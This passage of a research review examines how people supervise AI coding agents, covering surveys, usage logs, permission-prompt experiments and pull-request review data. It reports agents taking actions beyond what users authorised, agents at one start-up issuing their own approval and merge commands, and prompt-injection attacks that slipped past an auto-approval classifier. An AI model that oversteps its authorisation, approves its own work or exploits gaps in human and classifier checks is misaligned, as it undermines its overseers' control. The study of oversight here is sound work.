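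- Joint planning means agreeing on an approach with the agent and breaking the job into small pieces. One developer writes the crucial lines himself when the agent keeps missing the point.
- Live monitoring means watching the agent and stepping in.
- Later review means checking the result, for example by reading the changes or running tests.

Developers talked most about reviewing work after the agent finished, and rarely monitored agents live. The researchers suggest this was because the tasks were small and the agent finished before there was much to watch. Stepping in also worked poorly. One developer found that redirecting the agent didn't get it back on track, so she stopped it, rewrote her instruction and started again.

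The interviews help explain why Claude Code users reject so many more plans than commands. Several developers treated a good plan as evidence of good work and judged the result largely by the plan. Someone who does this has good reason to argue about the plan and then approve the commands with little scrutiny. But an agent can depart from its plan, and a developer who reviews only the plan won't notice.

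How strictly they reviewed code also depended on its purpose. One developer reads and approves every line of code that belongs to a larger system, because colleagues rely on him to know what it does. Others let agents run freely on prototypes. Averages from a log that doesn't separate prototypes from production code would hide this difference.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The four categories came partly from the interview questions, which asked what people did before, during and after a run. The interviews also took place before the longest agent turns got longer. If developers skipped live monitoring because tasks were short, longer tasks might have given them a reason to start.

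In the 2026 survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, and 40% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. These figures don't show that monitoring has become common since the 2025 interviews, because the two studies asked about it differently. Developers who described their routine in an interview rarely mentioned watching the agent, while survey respondents only had to tick a box that would be true of anyone who sometimes stops one.

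### Limits that builders set in 2025

In 2025, many people who built agents for others limited the agents' freedom before users had any choice. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) surveyed 306 agent builders between July and October 2025 and focused on 86 systems already in use or on trial. Of the 60 builders who answered the question, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% said fewer than five.

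The researchers also studied 20 teams in depth. Sixteen had their agents follow a workflow the team had laid out beforehand, and only one let its agent explore without constraints, inside an isolated environment. Teams said they had restricted their agents' autonomy because they couldn't otherwise make them reliable.

Pan and colleagues also report that 74% of builders relied on people to check whether an agent's output was correct, though only 31 answered that question. The figure includes checks made during development as well as in use. It is a share of builders, so it can't be compared with the 73% of API tool calls in which Anthropic found some human involvement.

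These answers describe an earlier generation of models and come from a sample drawn largely from the researchers' own networks and events, and the researchers advise against treating them as lasting estimates. They are still a useful reminder that a short run can reflect a limit set by the agent's builder as much as the user's caution.

### Who prefers to collaborate

Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, asked developers how they would like to work, even if they don't manage it in practice. One option was to divide the work cleanly, which leaves the developer free while the agent works. The other was to solve the task "hand-in-hand", which takes continuous attention but gives the developer a good grasp of the result.

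The researchers analysed answers collected in August and September 2026 from 242 people, of whom 171 used coding agents at least monthly. Among these users, 34% leaned towards collaboration for a familiar change whose result is easy to check, and 78% did for work on an unfamiliar part of the system where mistakes wouldn't be obvious. Non-users were slightly less likely than users to prefer collaboration on the simple task, so the preference doesn't look like a beginner's habit that people lose with practice.

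In written answers, developers said they divide the work when they know what they want and can easily check the result, or when they want to do something else in the meantime. They collaborate to understand the code, to keep the agent on course, or because they don't expect it to be reliable. Some preferences had nothing to do with the task. One developer wrote that "The dream is 0% collab 100% divide", while another feared losing his skills.

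About 86% of respondents also said that mainly or only a person should judge whether a change is ready to ship, while 66% gave the agent most or all of the work of implementing a change and checking it with automated tests. This resembles the split between planning and execution in Anthropic's session data. Respondents were evenly divided on who should review a change for gaps and risks, with 36% favoring a person, 36% favoring the agent, and the rest in the middle.

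These answers don't match the categories in usage logs directly, because developers mean different things by collaboration. Some used the word for the whole process of planning with the agent, leaving it to write the code alone, and then reviewing the result. One respondent used it for a step where the agent checks the code for inconsistencies. A developer who plans for ten minutes and then lets the agent run for forty may call this collaboration, while telemetry would record one long turn that nobody interrupted.

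About 63% of the respondents who named a country worked in Germany, although their answers were close to everyone else's. A Claude model did much of the sorting of written answers under human direction, and the researchers use the results to show which views exist, not how common each one is.

### Delegation and optimism

Unlike the developer studies, the Economic Index Survey, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, measures delegation from usage records rather than people's memory. Anthropic linked the answers of about 9,700 people to their use of Claude between mid-May and early June. For each person, it randomly sampled up to 20 sessions and calculated the share that counted as automation under the Economic Index's definition.

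People with a higher automation share said that AI could already do more of their work, and they expected it to do more in a year's time. They were also more optimistic about AI's effect on their pay, job security, chances of finding a new job, and the meaning, independence and human contact in their work. The link was strongest for pay and finding a job.

Anthropic suggests that the first result may arise because people who hand over whole tasks learn what AI can do, or because people who already believe in AI hand over more. It also concedes that enthusiasts may both delegate more and feel more hopeful. Controlling for how long people had used Claude.ai barely changed the estimates on optimism, but sign-up date is a poor measure of enthusiasm, since early users may have grown sceptical and new ones may be enthusiastic.

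How people entered the sample probably matters more. Anthropic invited a random sample of Claude users, who chose whether to answer, and then dropped anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period. People who tried handing over their work, were disappointed and went back to doing it themselves would probably be missing, which would make delegators look more contented than if Anthropic had followed everyone who tried it.

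The sample also differs from the general workforce. About 30% of respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, which make up 4% of US employment. Only 12% were women. After Anthropic accounted for occupation, women's automation share was 7.3 percentage points lower than men's, so a sample with more women would probably show less delegation.

Twenty sessions give only a rough idea of how one person works. Someone who automates half of her sessions could easily appear in the data at 30% or 70%. Random errors like this usually make a relationship look weaker than it is, so they are unlikely to have created the link with optimism.

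The optimism is a forecast, and people's reports about their own skills are hard to check. Heavier delegators were more likely than lighter ones to say that AI had made their skills more valuable, and about as likely to say they were learning more. Anthropic acknowledges that people's skills can erode while they report both. In a related pattern, Ververs and colleagues found that trust in AI tools rose with use, while worry about relying on them too much stayed about the same.

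### Stated caution and logged behaviour

Several answers from Salerno and colleagues have a rough counterpart in Anthropic's logs:

| | What practitioners said | What Anthropic's logs show |
|---|---|---|
| Answering prompts | 48% read requests carefully | Users approved 93% of prompts, later 97% |
| Stopping the agent | 69% interrupt, redirect or stop it when necessary | Users interrupted about 5% to 9% of turns |
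| Standing permission | 22% refuse it and want a prompt each time | 62% of users had used bypass mode or "don't ask again" for a shell command |

The survey answers in all three rows are compatible with the logs. If everyone answered the same number of prompts and only the careful 48% ever refused any, that group would need to refuse about 6% of its prompts to produce an approval rate of 97%. Someone who stops an agent once in twenty turns can truthfully say that she interrupts it when necessary. In the third row, up to 78% of respondents could have given a standing permission, which is more than the 62% in the logs.

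The reasons people give for stepping in also match the logs. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 65% said they intervene because the agent misunderstood the task, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command. In Anthropic's classification of interruptions, corrections and missing context were likewise the most common reasons, and danger wasn't among the top five. Two groups of researchers reached similar results by different methods, which makes this one of the better-supported findings about supervision.

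The limits people state are harder to reconcile with the habits they report. Most of Salerno's respondents would never let an agent see sensitive data, yet 21% of the developers in the other survey often let one read secrets without closely reviewing the request. The samples are different, and the 21% may all be developers who never set such a limit. But people can only enforce a limit on requests they read, so a developer who refuses access to passwords in principle may still grant it when busy.

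People also tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study that found a gap between what code reviewers intended to do and what they did. People are therefore easier to believe when they admit carelessness than when they claim care, although the 64% includes some approvals that needed no close reading. Researchers could measure the gap with a linked survey like Anthropic's, by asking people whether they read permission prompts and then checking how quickly they answer them and how often they refuse.

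## Experiments: what approval prompts catch

Researchers can test whether people read permission prompts by showing them a dangerous request and recording whether they approve it. In the largest such experiment, run by Anthropic in 2026, people approved most of the dangerous commands. Participants in two smaller independent experiments were more attentive but still approved 40% to 55% of the requests they should have refused. People who stop approving each action therefore often lose less protection than the settings data suggest, though careful reviewers lose a lot.

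Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but that rate alone doesn't prove they are careless. If an agent made 1,000 requests and 10 were dangerous, users would refuse 30 at that rate, and those 30 could include all of the dangerous requests or none of them.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The vendor recorded each tester's answer.

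The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The margin of error on the testers' refusal rate is about two percentage points.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. Both stopped 137 commands, and neither stopped 110. Adding these testers as a second check behind the classifier would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers caught about 5% of the commands the classifier missed and 15% of those it blocked, so the commands that were hard for the classifier seem to have been hard for people too.

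Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, part of the decline may be because people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts.

Fatigue within the session explains little of the overall result. If all the testers had refused at the early rate, they would have caught about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143, and missed the other 874. Testers missed most of the dangerous commands from the start. They may have brought a habit of approving from earlier work, found the commands hard to interpret, or not cared what happened in a test environment.

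### What the test environment changes

The testers had none of their own code, data or customers at risk. A tester who approved the deletion of a database may have read the command and correctly concluded that nobody would lose anything, but the experiment counted this as missing the danger. A developer has much more reason to stop the same command when it targets her employer's database, so the 13.6% figure probably understates how much people catch in their own work.

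Knowing they were being evaluated could have had the opposite effect on the testers, because people tend to try harder when someone is watching. But they believed they were in a coding study, so they probably put most of the extra effort into the code.

Anthropic also sells the alternative that did so well, and its announcement calls the commands clearly dangerous but doesn't list them. If Anthropic chose commands that its classifier has explicit rules against, such as mass deletion or sending private data outside the company, the classifier had an advantage. The gap might have been smaller with more commands whose danger depends on the situation.

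The announcement doesn't report how often testers refused harmless prompts either. That rate matters because a tester who refused everything would have caught every dangerous command but been useless as a reviewer. To match the classifier, though, people would have had to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands. Higher stakes might narrow that gap but are unlikely to close it.

### Independent experiments on approval

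People did better in experiments by researchers with no product to sell. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's proposed actions. In one scenario, a user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains.

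Volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt with a short description approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. The share fell to 43.3% when the prompt showed the exact details of the action, and to 32.5% when it showed the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps. It fell to 24.2% when the researchers rearranged the same log into a single statement of what the action would do. The difference between the last two versions could be due to chance, because each had only 20 participants.

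The extra information took time to read. The median decision took 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 33 seconds with the rearranged log. At the slower pace, a person would need more than nine hours to answer 1,000 requests. Volunteers also refused about 14% of legitimate requests with the rearranged log, compared with 8% with the ordinary prompt.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people with no professional software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. People who answered a prompt for every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far.

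For a second group, a model let eight routine actions through and asked the participant about the other ten, which included all seven unrequested ones. Answering fewer prompts didn't make these participants more careful, and they blocked slightly less, 53.9%. But a session of 18 prompts may be too short for fatigue to set in.

A third group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions the agent asked about. They blocked only about 40% of the seven unrequested actions. Participants in all three groups felt similarly in control, which is a reason to be cautious about surveys in which developers describe themselves as attentive.

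Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which the user hadn't requested but might well have welcomed. The participants also had no money or private messages of their own at risk.

Bad requests made up half of the total in Hossain and colleagues' experiment and seven of 18 in Yan's, far more than anyone would expect from a working agent. People who have just refused two suspicious requests have more reason to examine the next one than people who have just approved 50 harmless test runs. Reviewing was also the participants' only job, whereas Anthropic's testers were doing coding work. These differences could explain much of the gap between the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers caught and the 45% to 60% that participants caught with ordinary prompts.

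### Checking the result instead

A developer who turns off permission prompts may intend to check the finished work instead. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tested how well people do this. Its 36 participants each used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. The researchers had told participants beforehand that the checks covered only basic functions.

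Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent nearly 11 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and under six on those where they didn't, so review time may be a better sign of a review's quality than the reviewer's confidence.

In two other tasks, the agent's code visibly failed the checks. When a hidden defect came right after one of these failures, participants caught 12 of 24 defects. When one correct piece of work came in between, they caught one of 11. Those 11 cases came from six people, and the tasks varied a lot in difficulty, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the effect is real, a single good result is enough to make people relax, and people using agents that rarely fail visibly will have few reminders to look harder.

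The seven advanced Python programmers resolved 57% of the hidden defects, while the six beginners resolved 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Using agents a lot evidently doesn't by itself teach people to find an agent's mistakes, though Anthropic has argued that experienced users replace approval with monitoring.

### Older research on warnings and automation

Psychologists and engineers studied inattentive supervisors long before AI agents existed. Dissanayake and colleagues trace the problem to Lisanne Bainbridge's "ironies of automation". She argued that when a machine takes over routine work, people become its supervisors but lose the practice they need to step in when it fails. Later research found that people monitor a machine less closely when it is usually reliable.

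Security researchers found something similar with warnings. A 2012 study that Hossain and colleagues cite found that few phone users paid attention to or understood the permissions an app requested during installation. Other research found that people accept consent dialogs that resemble familiar boilerplate without much thought, and that they pay less attention with repetition, an effect called habituation. But the design of a warning makes a large difference, so the low detection rate among Anthropic's testers may partly reflect the prompts they saw.

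Most approval prompts in coding agents show a command but not its effect, so someone could read every such prompt and still miss the danger. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that products give users the most information for file edits and whole plans, and the least for individual commands, which make up most prompts.

In simulated sessions, *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found that showing fewer prompts to counter habituation helped only if the remaining prompts covered the actions that mattered. Each prompt in the simulation made the next approval more likely. The researchers assumed the strength of this fatigue effect and did not measure it, so the result may not hold for real users.

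### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real work by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used only accounts whose owners had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. It also scored how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action.

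Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm rated 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval did worse at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, and the announcement doesn't report how many sessions the company flagged in each mode. Suppose users ran 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the agent caused serious unrequested harm in 24 of each. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 auto mode sessions and 381 manual ones, the shares would be 2.4% and 6.3%, even though the two modes were equally dangerous. The safety systems could flag more auto mode sessions if the agent runs for longer in that mode, or if they also flag attempts that the classifier blocked.

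Auto mode was optional at the time, so users also chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. Users who followed that advice would have used manual approval for live databases and shared systems, where a mistake can easily reach 7, and auto mode for safer work.

Serious harm can also happen in a manual session when nobody has approved a prompt without reading it. A saved allow-rule may have let the harmful command run without a prompt, and auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules, which could account for some of the difference. Other users may have read the prompt and wanted the action, although they hadn't mentioned it in their instructions. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence than the tester experiment, where everyone answered the same kind of prompt. It also leaves out sessions in bypass mode, so it doesn't show what happens with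 no check at all.

### How often the classifier is wrong

When it introduced auto mode, Anthropic reported that the mode's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work. The classifier let through 17% of a set of "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. That set had only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be about 9% to 30%. The actions came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set leaves out any overeager actions that nobody noticed.

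In most of the misses that Anthropic's engineers examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The engineers write that for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression". This doesn't conflict with their later claim that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure, because that claim concerns typical users.

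The classifier's miss rate partly reflects Anthropic's choice to accept more misses in exchange for far fewer blocks of harmless actions. On its own, the quick first pass missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. The slower second pass cut these false blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%.

False blocks may also account for some of the blocks that customers report. Anthropic says that about 10% of sessions at Gusto have included a block since mid-May, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-block rate of 0.4% per action, a session of about 26 actions has a 10% chance of at least one block even if the agent does nothing wrong.

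Apollo Research, an AI safety company working with Anthropic, found that the classifier missed 12% of Apollo's artificial attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs, another company that Anthropic hired, made 720 attempts to hijack the agent with planted instructions, and none succeeded in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode. The models themselves were resisting nearly all of these attacks, so the test provides little evidence of what the classifier adds.

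Willison wanted more independent confirmation of that result. Later that month, the researcher Rehberger published an attack on auto mode that worked in three or four of every five runs, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. He warned that so few runs can't establish a general success rate, but they do show that the risk is not zero.

Independent researchers have also tested the classifier without an attacker. In *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), Ji, Li and colleagues gave Claude Code 128 tasks with clear goals but unclear limits on what the agent could change. Auto mode allowed 81.0% of the actions that went too far. Over a third of all actions were file edits inside the project, which skip the classifier. Among the actions it checked, the classifier missed 70.3% of the excessive ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

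Ji and colleagues say their results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because their tasks were deliberately ambiguous and ordinary work mostly isn't. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) adds that some of the blocks Ji and colleagues count as errors may have been defensible, since it was unclear what the user had authorised. The test is from April 2026, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since. But vague instructions are common in practice, and Anthropic's own engineers found that the classifier's most common mistake was misjudging consent.

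Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested auto mode on 682 programming tasks that could lead to harm. With auto mode, 14.8% of the tasks led to harm, compared with 19.7% when nothing checked the agent. In a second set of tasks, the agent's command started a program that contained the harmful code, and the shares were 62.7% with auto mode and 71.6% without a check. The researchers used other companies' models as both agent and classifier, and ran the unchecked agent in different software, so the figures are evidence about judging commands by their text, not about Anthropic's product as sold.

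Wu and colleagues did much better by running each command in an isolated copy of the project and giving a reviewing model a short report of what had happened. Harm fell to 6.7% in the first set and 7.8% in the second. Like the text-based classifier, people who approve commands from an ordinary prompt can't see what a command does before they decide, so a more attentive reviewer would still miss some of this harm.

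### A thousand requests under each setting

The experiments make it possible to estimate what happens to the 1,000 requests in the earlier example, 10 of which are dangerous:

| Who or what checks the requests | Dangerous requests stopped, out of 10 | Harmless requests stopped, out of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (bypass mode) | 0 | 0 |
| A user who detects danger as often as Anthropic's testers | 1.4 | 29 |
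| A user like those in Yan's first group | 6.0 | 58 |
| Auto mode, with the misses from the tester experiment | 8.9 | 4 |
| Auto mode, with the misses on overeager actions | 8.3 | 4 |

The second row assumes that the user refuses 3% of all requests, as Claude Code users do. Some of her 29 refusals of harmless requests may be sensible, because people also refuse a command when they want the agent to do something else. If she answers all her prompts late in long sessions, when the testers caught about 5% of dangerous requests, she stops one in every 2,000 prompts.

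When this user switches to bypass mode, 10 dangerous requests get through instead of 8.6, an increase of about 16%. For a user like those in Yan's first group, the number rises from four to 10. On these figures, both users would be safer in auto mode, which would let through one or two. Auto mode's advantage could disappear on ambiguous tasks like those Ji and colleagues devised, where the classifier would miss about seven of 10 dangerous actions, though people might do no better.

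The share of dangerous requests is unknown. If one in every 1,000 requests were dangerous, the classifier would block about four harmless requests per 1,000 and, on average, less than one dangerous one, so most of its blocks would be mistakes. Users who noticed this might start overriding blocks out of habit, much as they now approve prompts.

### What users give up when they stop approving

The growth in auto-approval would matter most if users had been catching dangerous actions before they changed their settings. People who approved prompts by habit lose little protection when they switch, and a count of approved actions greatly overstates that loss. A developer who was reading every command loses much more.

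Prompts also have uses that these experiments didn't measure. A prompt stops the agent until someone returns, so the agent can't spend an hour on the wrong approach. It also gives the user a chance to correct a misunderstanding, which is a more common reason for stepping in than danger.

If manual approval caught little, human oversight was already weak before users relaxed it. People who switch from approval prompts to auto mode may therefore be less involved but better protected from dangerous commands. Bypass mode doesn't offer that protection, and as of June 2026 a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in it. Those users depend on interrupting the agent in time or finding its mistakes afterwards, and participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues missed most of the defects that had not been flagged.

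## Evidence from outside the AI developers' own reports

Most figures so far come from companies that sell AI agents. Outsiders can check them only through traces that agents leave elsewhere, such as companies' AI bills, session logs that programmers choose to publish, and software projects' review records. These traces broadly confirm that most runs are short and that users seldom interrupt them. The evidence on whether people check the finished work is less reassuring. At one company that researchers followed for over two years, the share of code changes that no person reviewed roughly tripled. Studies of open-source projects contradict one another.

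### Weekend use by businesses

Ramp, a payments company, has data on its customers' card spending and AI use. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Kharazian (2026) reasons that if agents worked around the clock without direction, businesses would spread their AI use more evenly over the week than their other activity, and the weekend share would grow. Instead, Sunday's share of weekly tokens fell from 9.8% in the fourth quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to Sunday's 6.5% share of card transactions and well below the 14.3% that an even spread would give. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

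The data are much stronger evidence that people start agents' work on weekdays than that they supervise it. Token counts show when the work happened but not whether anyone was watching. A developer who turns on bypass mode on a Tuesday morning, hands over a long job and goes into a meeting uses tokens on a weekday, just like a colleague who approves every command.

Even the claim about who starts the work is open to doubt. A reader of Kharazian's letter pointed out that an agent could answer every support request on its own and still do most of its work from Monday to Friday, because that is when customers write. The same would be true of an agent that starts whenever a colleague submits code. The reader suggested recording who or what started each run and who acted on the result, which would settle the question.

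Sunday's share also fell too far to be a simple measure of autonomous work. If always-on agents used tokens evenly over seven days and all other use followed card spending, the agents would have produced about 42% of tokens in late 2025 and none by the third quarter of 2026. Businesses are unlikely to have stopped two fifths of their AI use in the same months that Codex users began handing over much larger jobs. It is more likely that the mix of users changed, for example because the early ones included more enthusiasts who worked at weekends. Even with the falling share, businesses used more tokens on Sundays at the end of the period than at the start if total use rose by more than about 56%.

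The figures cover only Ramp's customers, and Kharazian doesn't say how many firms that includes. Still, the pattern suggests that these firms don't schedule much work to run overnight or on weekends. It is consistent with the growth in Codex requests for work that would take a person a day, since an agent may finish that work within an afternoon.

### Coding sessions that anyone can read

Some programmers use a tool called Entire to record their sessions with coding agents and publish the logs alongside their code. For *SWE-chat* (2026), Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues at Stanford University collected almost 18,000 of these sessions from 589 users, covering January to September 2026. About 69% came from Claude Code, so its figures can be set beside Anthropic's:

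| Claude Code sessions | SWE-chat | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | About 20 seconds | About 45 seconds |
| Length that one turn in a thousand exceeds | 55 minutes | From under 25 to over 45 minutes, depending on the month |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on who wrote the code | About 5% for newcomers, about 9% for experienced users |
| Which is more common | Users interrupting | Claude stopping to ask |

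In both sources, most turns are very short, a few are very long, and users interrupt fewer than one in ten. The sources differ on the last row, which shows how often Claude stopped to ask for clarification. It did so in only about 3% of turns in SWE-chat, and Baumann and colleagues call the gap with Anthropic's figure surprising. Different definitions may explain some of the gap. SWE-chat appears to count uses of Claude Code's dedicated tool for asking questions, whereas Anthropic had a model judge why Claude stopped, which would also pick up a question typed at the end of an ordinary reply.

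SWE-chat also measures pushback, which Anthropic's interruption rate leaves out. Users push back when they let the agent finish and then use their next message to correct it, reject the work or report that it doesn't run. Baumann and colleagues found pushback in about 46% of turns, roughly ten times as often as interruptions, so people do much of their supervising just after a turn ends.

A small language model identified the pushback, and its judgment of whether a message was pushback matched human labels on only 79 of 100 test messages. If all its mistakes went in one direction, the true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 67%, though even 25% would be several times the interruption rate. Pushback is also weak evidence that the user read the code, because a user can report a broken button without opening a file.

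Over the same months, agents wrote more of the code. Baumann and colleagues call a session "vibe coding" when the agent wrote at least 99% of the lines that the user saved to the project. These sessions rose from under 20% of all sessions in February to over 50% in recent months, and averaged 41% over the whole period. In another 25% of sessions, the agent wrote none of the saved code and only explained, searched or ran commands. The measure doesn't capture how closely people checked the work, so a session counts as vibe coding even if the developer read every line and changed nothing.

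Users pushed back about as often in vibe coding sessions as in others, and the rates of interruption and pushback stayed roughly stable from January to September. People in this group therefore handed over more of the writing but corrected the agent about as often per message. Corrections per action could still have fallen, a caveat that also applies to Anthropic's interruption rates.

The logs also support Anthropic's finding that users examine plans more closely than commands. Claude Code's request to begin work after finishing a plan made up only 0.1% of the agents' tool calls, yet it was the last call before 14.7% of interruptions.

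SWE-chat users are early adopters who agreed to publish their work, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own project. Someone who abandons a session without saving any code leaves no record, so the dataset leaves out some of the worst failures. The dataset also more than tripled in size between April and September, and new users could account for some of the rise in vibe coding.

### Who accepts the agent's code

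Users kept 65% of the lines that agents wrote in vibe coding sessions, compared with 56% in sessions where the person wrote some of the code. Baumann and colleagues note that agents may have written better code in the vibe coding sessions, or users may have checked it less carefully. A security scanner found 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 saved lines in vibe coding, about three times the rate for jointly written code, so users evidently missed some problems. However, a third of the weaknesses across all sessions were of a single type, and agents may have written more of the files where it occurs.

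In 2025, when acceptance rates were already hard to interpret, Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied tens of thousands of Cursor users. According to Cursor, he measured how often they sent requests to its agent and accepted the agent's edits. Companies merged 39% more pull requests after the agent became the default.

More experienced developers accepted more of the agent's code. Plushcap's *The productivity impact of coding agents*, a summary of Cursor's post, reports a 6% increase for each standard deviation of experience, roughly the gap between an average developer and one more experienced than five in six of the others. This seems similar to Anthropic's finding that longer-standing users auto-approve more, but it compares senior with junior developers rather than old with new users of the product.

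Sarkar also analysed the first messages that people sent to the agent. According to the trade publication LeadDev, nearly two thirds asked it to write code, and more experienced developers were more likely to ask for a plan or an explanation. People who plan first may get code that needs less correction, which would raise the acceptance rate even if they reviewed it just as carefully. Cursor says that acceptance depends both on how well the code matches what the user wanted and on the user's threshold for accepting it. Only the threshold relates to oversight, and the acceptance rate doesn't show how much each factor contributes.

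### Pull requests that nobody reviewed

In June 2026 agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month, according to GitHub figures cited in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026). GitHub records who commented on each one, who approved it and who merged it into the main program, so researchers can count how often a person reviewed an agent's finished work.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in fairly popular open-source projects. About 61% had received no review, and AI tools alone had reviewed most of the rest. A person had reviewed about 16%.

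That figure partly reflects how little many projects review any code, whether agents or people write it. In projects that had pull requests from both, a person reviewed about 30% of the agents' and 31% of the people's. The reviewers' comments differed more. About a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. Excluding those instructions and routine commands to other automated systems, people wrote about 43 comments per 100 agent pull requests and 74 per 100 human ones. The sample also includes pull requests that maintainers never merged, so an unreviewed one didn't necessarily reach users.

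For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), researchers read 364 merged pull requests from AI agents and found that in 288 (79%) no reviewer had visibly asked for changes or made any. Reviewers had asked for or made changes to 29 of 49 pull requests from GitHub's Copilot but only one of 167 from Codex. Codex users may have checked the work inside Codex before opening the pull request, or a reviewer may have read it and found nothing to change.

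For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), Agarwal, Miller and colleagues collected the full history of the projects in another public dataset. The share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to around 14% by early 2026, about the same as for pull requests by people. The researchers infer that projects were at first willing to merge agents' work unchecked and later began to treat it like people's work. If so, this form of oversight tightened while Claude Code users were moving away from approving each action.

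But Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' work gets either more or less independent review than people's, depending on whether the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer or as an author. That developer was the only person who examined the work in 40% of agent pull requests, compared with 21.5% of human pull requests that only one such insider had seen. If the developer with the login bug approves her agent's pull request, she may be an independent check on the agent or an author approving her own work.

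*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analyzes 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests by 400 people. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approvals of human pull requests fell over the same period in the same projects, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

Both trends could be real, since more pull requests can get a review while each reviewer approves more readily. The study attributes the readier approvals to habit, much like approval fatigue at permission prompts, but reviewers may also have learned which of an agent's changes are safe. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), also found that approvals rose with experience for 65% of reviewers. The quality of their comments didn't show the predicted decline, which makes pure rubber-stamping less likely.

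Other comparisons of agents' and people's work also disagree:

- Among outside contributors without special rights in a project, people's pull requests received a review from someone else 82.7% of the time and agents' only 63.6%, according to *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026).
- *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. The extra rounds could mean more care, or code that needed more fixing.
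- In five projects studied in *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), maintainers merged 12% of the agents' pull requests that no third party had approved, but 61% of the people's.

The last result arose because people merged their own unapproved work in 88% of those cases, while the agents, nearly all of them the coding agent Devin, used their own accounts and mostly had to wait for somebody else. An agent that runs under its user's account doesn't have this restriction. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of one financial start-up, found that agents there had issued approval and merge commands themselves, so an approval in a person's name doesn't prove that the person made the decision.

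Code reviews are also moving to places where researchers can't see them. The company Zed has built a tool in which developers review changes within their conversations with agents, and it has turned off pull requests for the tool's own code. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* reports that 33 people had made 570 changes there by 16 September 2026. A study of pull requests would miss all of these changes, even those that developers had reviewed carefully.

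### Reviewers at one company

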